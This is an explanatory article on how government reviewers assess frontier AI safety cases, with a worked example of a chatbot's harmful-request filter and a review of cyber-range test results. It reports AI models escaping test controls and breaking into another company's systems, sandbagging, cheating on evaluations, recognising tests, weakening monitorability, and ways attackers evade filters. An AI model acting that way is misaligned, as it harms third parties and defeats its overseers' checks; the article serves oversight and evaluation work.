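# Judging AI safety cases in government: the skills reviewers need and how developers share information with them

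## What a safety case is and why its reader depends on the developer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by tests and records, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to build, buy, license or release the system. A reviewer examines the argument, and a decision-maker acts on the result. In AI policy, the term mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies produce. A government that receives a safety case for such a model needs people who can judge it and information held mostly by the company that wrote it.

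The definition of a safety case comes from older industries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard: a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe in one particular use and environment (*Safety cases at AISI*, 2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a case into four parts and sketches what each might contain for a chatbot-like model on general release.

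| Part | What it sets out | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting and the assumptions | Anyone with a free online account can use the model; an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | The top claim, saying what "safe enough" means | The yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million |
| Argument | The smaller claims that together imply the top one | The model is too weak to cause such harm, because it crosses none of a list of capability "red lines" |
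| Evidence | The tests and records behind each claim | Expert advice on where the red lines belong, test results, a report by outside testers who attacked the system, a forecast of later improvements |

Researchers use the term "inability argument" for an argument that the model could not do the damage even if it tried. Buhl and her co-authors offer this one as an illustration and do not claim that it is sound.

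Nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million yearly chance by running tests, so the developer has to argue for the figure. It holds only if the experts drew the red lines in the right places, the testers drew out the most the model can do (known as elicitation), and the forecast is right. The sketch allows for a year of better prompting and better surrounding software, and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion loses its support, even if every test result is accurate. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubting a claim or its evidence a defeater, and much of a reviewer's work is looking for defeaters.

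Two other kinds of document overlap with safety cases. The first, a safety framework, is a developer's company-wide policy for identifying and managing severe risks. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. Some frameworks now serve legal purposes too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

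To make a safety case, a developer must do more than show that it followed its framework. As Buhl and colleagues point out, the case must also justify the framework by explaining why the thresholds are set where they are and why a system below them is safe enough to release in the chosen way. A framework leaves much of that reasoning implicit.

A risk report, a developer's written assessment of the risks of particular models, is closer to a safety case. It may exist in a full private version and a redacted public one. It can contain most of the evidence that a safety case would, but a safety case must also include an argument that the evidence suffices for a stated level of safety. A collection of relevant findings or a checklist of good practices the developer followed is not enough.

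### From hazardous industries to AI

Safety cases developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance used to mean following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways may now need a regulator to approve a safety case before they receive a licence, and the practice has spread to aerospace, defence and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that some safety researchers believe safety cases create false assurance because a sound one is so hard to write and review.

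The idea reached frontier AI around 2024. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for highly capable models, and Google DeepMind had named a safety case tested by attackers as one of its levels of protection. AISI began working with two frontier developers and several research groups to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. One of those groups was the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and her co-authors argued in their paper that safety cases suit the industry. They reasoned that the technology changes too fast for detailed regulations to stay adequate, and that there are only a few developers, which can afford the cost. Developers also know far more about their systems than any regulator does, so it is efficient to make them explain why those systems are safe.

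Developers know more about their systems than outsiders do, which makes it sensible for them to write the safety case but difficult for anyone else to check it.

### Who writes, reviews and decides

The developer writes the safety case. One group inside the company may review it and another may make the decision. At OpenAI, under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

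A technical institute outside the company can test the model and examine the argument without having any say over the model's release. One example is the UK government's AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and has no regulatory powers. Its American counterpart is CAISI, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since been renamed. CAISI's access to companies' models has depended on voluntary agreements. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model and impose fines.

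An outside auditor is a private body that does some of the same work as a technical institute. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The decision-maker may be a company's leadership, a minister or a regulator. A regulator can be both reviewer and decision-maker, as is common in licensing. For AISI the two roles are separate, so reviewers who find a serious flaw in a case depend on someone else to act on it.

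### Expertise and evidence

Judging even the simple sketch above takes knowledge that few officials have. A reader must know whether a test of hacking skill measures what matters and whether the testers tried hard enough. Buhl and colleagues say that a review body would ideally have expertise in frontier AI and risk assessment, enough staff to review cases in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model itself. They regard expertise as a real obstacle for regulators, who may have to pay unusually high salaries to recruit from the private sector. They argue that experience in other industries shows errors and confirmation bias can badly distort safety cases when the review body is weak. They think this may be even more true of AI, because there is so little settled practice that reviewers must rely more on their own judgement.

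The developer holds the evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much an outsider may be missing. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their controls and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in the August statement that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It also disclosed that on 7 August, eleven days before publication, it had determined that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

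Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case in June claiming that it monitored its most advanced models. The claim would have had real support, because the company was focusing its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. But a reviewer with only the document could not have discovered the runs that the monitoring left out.

Expertise does not make up for missing evidence, as the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident showed. Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), asked outside specialists whether the models involved had reached the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions and promised a technical report later. Johnson could apply the threshold to public information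 but could not check the answer against the company's records. Evidence was also missing in September, when OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns. In *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that the company was right to withhold the model, but that the information released did not reveal how likely it was to cause harm.

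In the opposite case, an office without specialists receives the complete record of a hacking test, including every prompt, transcript and score, and the record shows that the model failed. A specialist would ask whether the model had enough time, attempts and tools, and whether it might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A generalist is more likely to see a failed attack and conclude that the model has not crossed the red line. Sending this office more files would not help much, and might hurt, because reviewers could mistake the amount of material for thorough testing.

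The two problems also make each other worse. A reviewer who doesn't realise that unmonitored runs might exist won't ask about them, so a lack of expertise leads to a lack of evidence. Missing information also limits what reviewers can learn. Buhl and colleagues note that some of what developers know is tacit and may be difficult to convey even where the law requires them to share information. They also warn that a regulator which leaves companies to work out what counts as adequate safety may rely more on industry and build less expertise of its own.

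The reviewer's dependence on the developer is partly reduced by the convention that a system is assumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If evidence is missing or the argument is unclear, the reviewer can decline to accept the case, and the developer has to supply what is missing. This works for gaps that the reviewer can see, which is a good reason to keep the convention, but not for hidden ones such as the monitoring in the June example. It also works only if a refusal has consequences. A regulator that issues licences can withhold one, whereas AISI can only advise.

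### Practice in late 2026

Nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for the most advanced models. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say so on behalf of AISI in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, and the open questions they list include how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far to trust capability tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate over frontier AI safety cases as nascent.

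The easiest kind of safety case, which argues that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, is also becoming harder to make. In 2024 AISI could say that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. Once a developer suspects that a model has reached the developer's highest threshold for cyber capability, as OpenAI did with Astra, it can no longer base a case about cyberattacks on the model's lack of capability. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not misuse its capabilities. Buhl and colleagues foresaw this shift in 2024 and warned that such arguments lacked well-established methods. Outside readers will find these arguments harder to judge because fewer people know how to assess them and the evidence concerns the company's internal controls.

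OpenAI has nonetheless begun to build the practice into its work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily be made as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It also said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that the requirement also applies before such a run starts and that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into effect internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), it separates research, use by staff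 and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

Companies use these arrangements mostly to persuade their own decision-makers. 卜 lists the readers of the training cases as senior leaders, each with a veto, along with internal oversight bodies and auditors. A government institute that wants to read a case must negotiate for access or have a legal right to request it.

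## Reviewing a safety case, step by step

Frontier AI has no settled procedure for reviewing safety cases, but the nuclear industry does. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites, and its specialist inspectors assess operators' safety cases before it permits work to go ahead. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) explains how they should do this. Much of the advice carries over to AI. One large difference is that a nuclear inspector can usually compare a submission with practices the regulator has already judged good enough, while an AI reviewer mostly can't.

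A review can move in order from defining what the case covers to recommending acceptance or rejection, though reviewers often return to an earlier step when they find something unexpected. In an invented example, a developer wants to release a chatbot whose underlying model can write working code for breaking into computer networks. The developer has therefore added a filter, a smaller AI model that reads each request and blocks the harmful ones. In the safety case, the developer claims that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, citing a test in which staff sent 300 harmful requests and the filter blocked them all. The developer concludes that the chatbot is safe enough to release.

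### Fix the system, the setting and the decision

The reviewer starts by writing down which version of the model the case covers, who will be able to use it and by what route, how long the case should hold, and what decision depends on it. If nobody specifies these, the system the developer tested can differ from the one it releases. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors that the regulator reissued in June 2026, lists typical symptoms of poor cases. One is that the case doesn't match the actual state of the plant, sometimes because nobody considered the combined effect of many modifications. With an AI model, the reviewer can check whether the version number and date in the test report match those in the release plan.

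In the example, staff tested the filter through the public chat app, but the release plan also lets business customers connect their own software directly to the model. Evidence about the app alone can't support the whole release, so the reviewer can either limit the review to the app or ask for tests of both routes.

The reviewer also has to decide how much of the system's life to ask about. Feakins and colleagues, writing from the safety engineering tradition, object that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model by saying that tests at release found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. On this view, the reviewer should ask what the developer did during training to make the model less useful to attackers, and what it will do after release. A reviewer with only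 two weeks may have to concentrate on the release, but should then record that nobody examined the earlier decisions.

Before reading much further, the reviewer should write down what a good case for this system would contain. Dallas recommends this to inspectors as a defence against passive reading. The list is especially useful for finding omissions, which are often the most serious faults in a case. For the chatbot, a reviewer might expect four things that the developer's case lacks: tests in several languages, attempts by skilled attackers to get around the filter, a check that the filter runs on every route to the model, and a plan for finding failures after release.

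### Test the safety objective

A developer can prove its top claim and still leave too much risk if it chose too weak a safety objective. An objective can be a number, such as the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch. British nuclear operators must keep within legal limits and also reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator that meets the limits can't ignore a cheap way to reduce risk further.

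Britain has not settled what level of risk from frontier AI is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, beginning with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Until someone defines them, the reviewer has to work out what the developer's own objective would mean in practice.

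If users send a million harmful requests a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows up to 1,000 harmful answers. The rate also applies to each request, and one attacker can send many. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single success could do. A phishing email adds little to what criminals can already write, but working code for an attack on a hospital's network could do serious damage.

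Reviewers can easily accept a target because it is precise or because it comes from the developer's published framework. They should be suspicious if the developer gives no reasoning for the number, or gives it only after the results. ONR describes a similar problem in nuclear cases, where the argument that risks are as low as practicable comes after the decisions and looks "bolted on".

When the risk is too uncertain to estimate, the reviewer can look at the hazard instead. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) allows inspectors to focus mainly on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For the chatbot, the reviewer would ask what the model could help someone do if the filter failed completely.

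The decision-maker is responsible for deciding how much harm the public should bear. A reviewer who accepts the developer's number for acceptable harm without comment makes that decision instead.

### Restate the argument and find its assumptions

The reviewer now rewrites the argument in plain sentences, without looking at the developer's wording. The chatbot case comes down to three:

1. The filter blocked all 300 harmful requests in the test.
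2. Therefore it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests.
3. Therefore the chatbot is safe enough to release.

Each "therefore" depends on assumptions the developer didn't state. To get from the test to the failure rate, the reader must assume that 300 requests are enough, that they resemble what real users will send, that staff correctly judged what counted as a block, and that the developer hadn't adjusted the filter using those same requests. To get from the failure rate to safety, they must assume that the filter covers every route to the model and that the harmful answers that still get through do tolerable damage.

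Published templates can help with this step, but they need the same scrutiny. A template on cyberattacks from researchers at AISI has the top claim that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The supporting claims are that the model, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. As worded, neither covers a model that launches a conventional attack on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The omission may be deliberate, because the template is about misuse by people, but it leaves the top claim broader than the claims supporting it.

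Feakins and colleagues also fault the same template for resting its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can often spot this gap as a confident claim followed only by a reference. Dallas warns inspectors about safety cases with a huge amount of evidence and hardly any argument, and about the reverse.

A reviewer who finds a weak argument can either repair it or send it back. The reviewer can fill a small gap to see whether the case could work, but reviewers who supply the missing reasoning themselves may approve an argument the developer never made.

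### Check the evidence by sampling it

A full safety case may refer to thousands of test records. Checking all the evidence would be ideal, but even nuclear inspectors, who have legal powers and specialist staff, rarely do. Dallas tells inspectors to review the highest-level claims broadly, then take most of their samples from areas that are significant, new or highly uncertain, and a few from less important areas.

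The guidance particularly recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector follows a narrow topic through every layer of documents to the original data. For the chatbot, the reviewer could pick four of the 300 test requests and trace who wrote each one, which versions of the model and filter received it, exactly what came back, and who decided that this counted as a block. Three or four samples are enough for most inspections, according to Dallas, and the inspector should normally choose them, because an operator could pick flattering ones. An inspector who runs short of time should take fewer samples and examine each one just as deeply.

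Suppose one of the four records shows that the filter stopped the answer halfway, after the model had given the user a useful piece of attack code, but staff counted it as a block. Dallas advises inspectors to assume that such a weakness occurs elsewhere, and to check further samples for that weakness alone. If the reviewer checks the remaining records and finds two more such failures, the test had three failures in 300 and the developer's claim of a clean result is false.

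Sampling works well for finding faults in how the developer did the work, because these tend to recur, but it is poor at finding rare errors. If staff had misjudged only 1% of the records, a random sample of four would have about a 4% chance of including a misjudged one. So when the conclusion depends on there being no failures, as it does here, the reviewer needs someone to recheck all 300 results.

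Developers will also answer questions in meetings, and a reviewer should ask for evidence to support any answer the safety case depends on. If an engineer says that the filter also covers business customers, for example, the reviewer should ask for the configuration records. On less central matters, Dallas allows an inspector to accept a verbal assurance, for instance if it concerns a simple fact and comes from someone competent and authorised to give it. The inspector should then record the assurance and the person's name.

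### Work out what a clean test proves

Suppose the recheck finds no mistakes and the filter really did block all 300 requests. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests on which it fails, and assume that staff chose the test requests at random from those that real users would send. The chance that the filter blocks all *n* requests in a test is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A filter that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 requests would get through a test of 300 requests without a failure about 74% of the time. One that fails on 5 in 1,000, five times the claimed limit, would still do so 22% of the time. A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that a filter meets the claim.

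To find what the test does rule out, the reviewer looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the rate the developer claimed. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 if it allows for one failure.

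Reviewers can easily spot this error if they know to look for a developer reporting a failure rate of "0%" with no upper bound.

Even 3,000 clean tests provide little evidence about attackers who adapt. The calculation assumes that harmful requests are drawn at random, but attackers choose their requests. When the filter blocks one, they can rephrase it, translate it, break it into innocent-looking parts or hide it in a file. Once a version works, they can reuse it or share it with others. The filter might fail nearly every time on that version, even though it was too unusual to appear among the 3,000 test requests.

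To solve this, the developer needs a test in which skilled outsiders see how the filter responds and keep trying to beat it. Adding more requests from the same source won't help. The useful results are how much time and skill the outsiders needed and whether their method works repeatedly, which a percentage of blocked requests doesn't show.

### Check whether safeguards fail together

Now suppose the developer responds by replacing its filter with two cheaper ones. A request filter reads what the user sends, and an answer filter reads what the model writes back. Each misses 5% of harmful exchanges. The developer multiplies 5% by 5% and reports that only 0.25% will get past both.

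The multiplication is correct if the filters fail independently, meaning that the answer filter is as likely to catch an exchange the request filter missed as any other. If they miss exactly the same exchanges, the answer filter adds nothing and 5% get through, which is 20 times the calculated 0.25%. Even the lower figure exceeds the developer's original limit of 0.1%.

The developer can test whether the filters fail independently by running both on the same 1,000 harmful exchanges. The request filter should miss about 50. If failures are independent, the answer filter will miss only two or three of those 50. If it misses 40 of them, the combined failure rate is 4%. Reviewers should expect some overlap when a developer has built both filters from the same model or trained them on the same examples, because an unusual dialect or a coded message may get past both. Attackers will also look for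 requests that get past both. A combined failure rate that the developer calculated but didn't measure is a sign of trouble.

### List the reasons for doubt

Next, the reviewer writes down every possible defeater found so far and what it would take to resolve each one. For the original case with a single filter, the list might look like this.

| Defeater | What could resolve it |
|---|---|
| The filter doesn't cover business customers | Configuration records and tests by that route |
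| The developer adjusted the filter on the same 300 requests | A fresh set that the filter's builders have never seen |
| Staff counted partial answers as blocks | Someone independent rechecks every result |
| Real requests differ from the test requests | Tests in more languages and a comparison with real use |
| Attackers can adapt | Skilled outsiders try to beat the filter, with time and feedback |

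Developers are badly placed to write this list alone. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that people inside and outside the company attack the case to find flaws. They also propose deciding which defeaters to investigate first by considering how far each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. On those criteria, the reviewer should start by asking whether the filter covers the business customers. An engineer could answer that in an hour, and if it doesn't cover them, the case fails for a large part of the release. The work on adaptive attackers will take longer, but it should start early because this defeater is both likely and serious.

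A list on which the developer has marked every item "resolved" deserves suspicion. ONR associates poor nuclear cases with a "good news culture", in which authors assume the plant is safe and play down anything uncertain. Review teams can leave gaps too. Dallas warns that two specialists may each assume the other is covering a point on the boundary between their subjects. In the example, a cybersecurity expert might leave the choice of test requests to the statistician, who might assume the cybersecurity expert had checked it.

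### Judge how much confidence remains

Some doubts will remain, and the reviewer has to say how much they matter. Barrett and colleagues tried to do this with numbers, using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The method requires a logically sound and complete argument, a search for defeaters, and an account of the remaining doubts. It can also express confidence in the top claim as a probability.

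That probability is separate from any probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny and whose forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. "Sunny" is the claim, and 95% is the confidence it deserves. A developer can therefore replace a strong claim with a weaker one that deserves more confidence. The chatbot's 300 clean tests support "fewer than 1 in 100" with 95% confidence, but "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with only 26%.

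Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of AISI's cyber template. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated confidence in the conclusion in two ways. The first multiplies the components' probabilities, treating them as independent. The second adds up the doubts about each component and subtracts the total from 100%, which is more cautious because it doesn't assume independence. By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component. If confidence in each component is only 95%, confidence in the conclusion is about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and expected a complete safety case to be harder still. They noted that a case could do better if several different arguments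 supported the same claim, because the claim could still hold if one argument failed.

The same arithmetic helps a reviewer decide what to ask for next. Suppose the chatbot's developer runs 3,000 clean tests, giving 95% statistical confidence in its claimed failure rate. The reviewer judges that there is a 90% chance that the tested filter is the same as the released one, and a 70% chance that the test requests are a fair guide to real ones. Multiplying the three figures gives about 60%, though treating statistical confidence as a degree of belief is a simplification. Doubling the number of clean tests to 6,000 would raise the result only to 63%, while removing all doubt about the test requests would raise it to about 86%.

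The method is weakest in how it obtains its judgements. Barrett and colleagues suggest adapting the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, by replacing the experts with language models. They argue that this makes estimates easier to reproduce and potentially more transparent. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training may well miss the same things. Although Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, they considered the process worthwhile because it leads people to improve the case.

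A reviewer should distrust a confidence figure that doesn't show how it was calculated, particularly if it is very precise. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software offer an alternative to such figures by setting out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so reviewers have to explain in each case why they think the assurance work is sufficient.

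They must also explain it to people who may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues prefer diagrams to text for this. ONR, however, cites a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that complex coloured diagrams can dazzle people into overconfidence. A simple diagram would suit the decision-maker better than a complete map of the case. It would mark the weakest parts of the argument, with a sentence on what would happen if each were wrong.

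### Accept, accept with conditions, or reject

Nuclear inspectors rate a formal submission green, amber or red. Green means that any shortfalls are minor, and the inspector normally recommends permission. Amber means a significant shortfall, and the inspector considers withholding permission. Red means a major shortfall, and the regulator withholds permission until the operator fixes it. The rating applies to the case as the operator submitted it, before the regulator helped improve it. The same rule would be useful for AI, because a developer that needed the reviewer to find its mistakes may have missed others.

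Reviewers should reject the chatbot's safety case as it stands, because its evidence supports a failure rate ten times higher than the one it claims, it leaves out adaptive attackers, and it may not cover business customers. Dallas tells inspectors not to hesitate to reject an inadequate submission, but to identify its specific shortfalls. An inspector can explain what the law requires and encourage a solution, but the solution must be the operator's, because reviewers who design the fix will later have to judge their own work.

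Acceptance with conditions might suit a smaller release. The developer could offer the chatbot for three months, only through the app, to a few hundred security professionals whose identities it has checked. During that time, outside testers would try to get past the filter, and the developer would suspend access if the testers found a method that worked repeatedly. Conditions like these change the scope of the case, so the developer must rewrite its claim to match.

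Conditional acceptance goes wrong when it amounts to unconditional approval. One symptom of a poor case, according to ONR, is deferring easily fixed shortfalls to a future action plan with uncertain dates. In an AI safety case, phrases such as "we will continue to explore" are a similar sign. A proper condition includes a deadline and a consequence if the developer misses it. AISI has no power to block a release, so its conditions also depend on a developer or minister agreeing to act.

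Whatever the recommendation, the reviewer needs to record what the team examined, what it left out, and why it reached its judgement. Dallas points out that any accident would probably happen long after the assessment. By then, even a sound decision may be impossible to defend without a record.

### When no available evidence is enough

Some claims are impractical to establish by testing. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in ten million attempts, and those tests would still have to resemble real use. Other claims depend on methods whose reliability is still unknown.

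Many developers, for example, use one AI model to monitor another and stop it before it does harm, so a safety case for an AI agent may depend on the monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Evidence that a monitor worked well on an older model may also be poor evidence that it will work on a newer one. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

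AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the government a more general warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* of 29 November 2026. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

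The directors' point about missing evidence concerns substantially more capable systems, so it doesn't mean that every current safety case must fail. The chatbot's developer could still fix much of what is wrong with its case. But it might later submit a case for a far more capable successor, arguing that the filter and monitor will work on the new model because they worked on the current one. By AISI's own account, no reliable evidence supports that inference. Another 3,000 tests of the current model would make the case look stronger without supplying that evidence.

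In that situation the reviewer can ask the developer to narrow the claim, perhaps by limiting what the system can do, who can use it or how long it can run without supervision. If the narrower claim still depends on unproven methods, the reviewer should reject the case, because a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The reviewer should also make clear in the report whether the developer left out evidence it could have obtained, or whether nobody currently knows how to obtain it. More work by the developer may solve the first problem. In the second case, the reviewer should tell the decision-maker explicitly that approving the system means accepting a risk nobody can yet measure.

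## The skills a review needs

Few people could carry out that whole review alone. A statistician who can work out what can be concluded from 300 clean tests may not know how attackers get into a hospital's network. A security expert who knows this may never have seen people in an organisation persuade themselves to approve a bad design. A review team needs all the skills below, although one person may have several of them.

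| Skill | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and evaluation design | Weak attempts to draw out the model's abilities, cheating, faulty scoring, models that recognise a test |
| Statistics | Too few tests, a best result presented as typical, repeated runs that share one flaw |
| Subject knowledge, such as biology or cyber security | Test tasks that don't represent the real harm, dangerous routes nobody tested |
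| Safety engineering | Missing hazards, safeguards that fail together, changes made after the assessment |
| Analysis of arguments | Conclusions broader than their evidence, circular reasoning, words that change meaning |
| Knowledge of how organisations fail | Pressure to approve, unread reports, objections that never reached the decision-maker |
| Law | Promises nobody can enforce, compliance with a rule presented as proof of safety |

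Some problems take two of these skills to find. In October 2026, AISI reported on leaving dangerous data out of training as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. The safeguard was effective, but it might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further on their own examples. A biologist might confirm that the released model lacks the dangerous knowledge, while a machine learning specialist would ask how easily someone could put it back.

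Subject experts also judge whether a test represents the harm in question. Testers can't safely let a model help with a real weapon, so they use a harmless task that seems to need the same abilities. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives two examples of how the match can fail. Performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area couldn't show that a model was weak in the others. If the worry is about an inexperienced criminal, the test requests should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them.

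The machine learning specialist asks how the testers got the score. If they refined their prompts on the same tasks they later used for the test, the score may be too high. If another AI model marked the answers, someone should have compared its marks with those of human experts. The amount of computing allowed also matters, because AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap changes the capability a test measures. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which a reader who sees only the scores would miss.

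### A test with a mistake in its setup

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

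AISI set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The reviewer should work out which claims the results still support despite this mistake, rather than ignore the mistake or discard the results. The runs are strong evidence that both Astra models can take over a well-secured network from a foothold when nobody is defending it, but much weaker evidence that the models could have got the foothold by themselves.

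The number of runs doesn't help with the second claim. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78%, at 95% confidence, because a 78% success rate would produce 12 straight successes only about 5% of the time. But that figure applies to the network as AISI mistakenly configured it. Another thousand runs on the same network would narrow the estimate but provide no evidence about an attacker starting outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

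A head start also makes success weaker evidence of ability and failure stronger evidence of inability. If Sol had the same extra access, its failures are slightly better evidence of inability than failures on the intended network would be. They still wouldn't be enough to support a safety case, because AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts.

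The mistake also matters for OpenAI's own risk rating. One of the company's criteria for Critical cyber capability is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether an attack that starts inside the network is end to end. The models found and carried out everything after that point, so the results are substantial support for the rating, but they don't cover the first stage of an attack, which is getting into the network.

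The team also needs a security specialist to interpret test results that seem to conflict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's conclusion. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's mistake may account for some of the difference. They may also have allowed different amounts of time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), so a test that stopped after a day would have missed at least half of those successes.

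Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and found almost no improvement, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so it couldn't test whether the models would have escaped notice. A specialist would therefore be wary of using AISI's result to predict what happens on a network with active defenders.

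AISI disclosed its own mistake, which makes its report easier to trust. Other testers make mistakes too. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said a configuration error had given models internet access during some of its evaluations. A model with internet access might look up a solution instead of working one out. When a developer's safety case describes months of testing without a fault, the reviewer should ask who was checking the tests for errors.

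### When a model recognises a test

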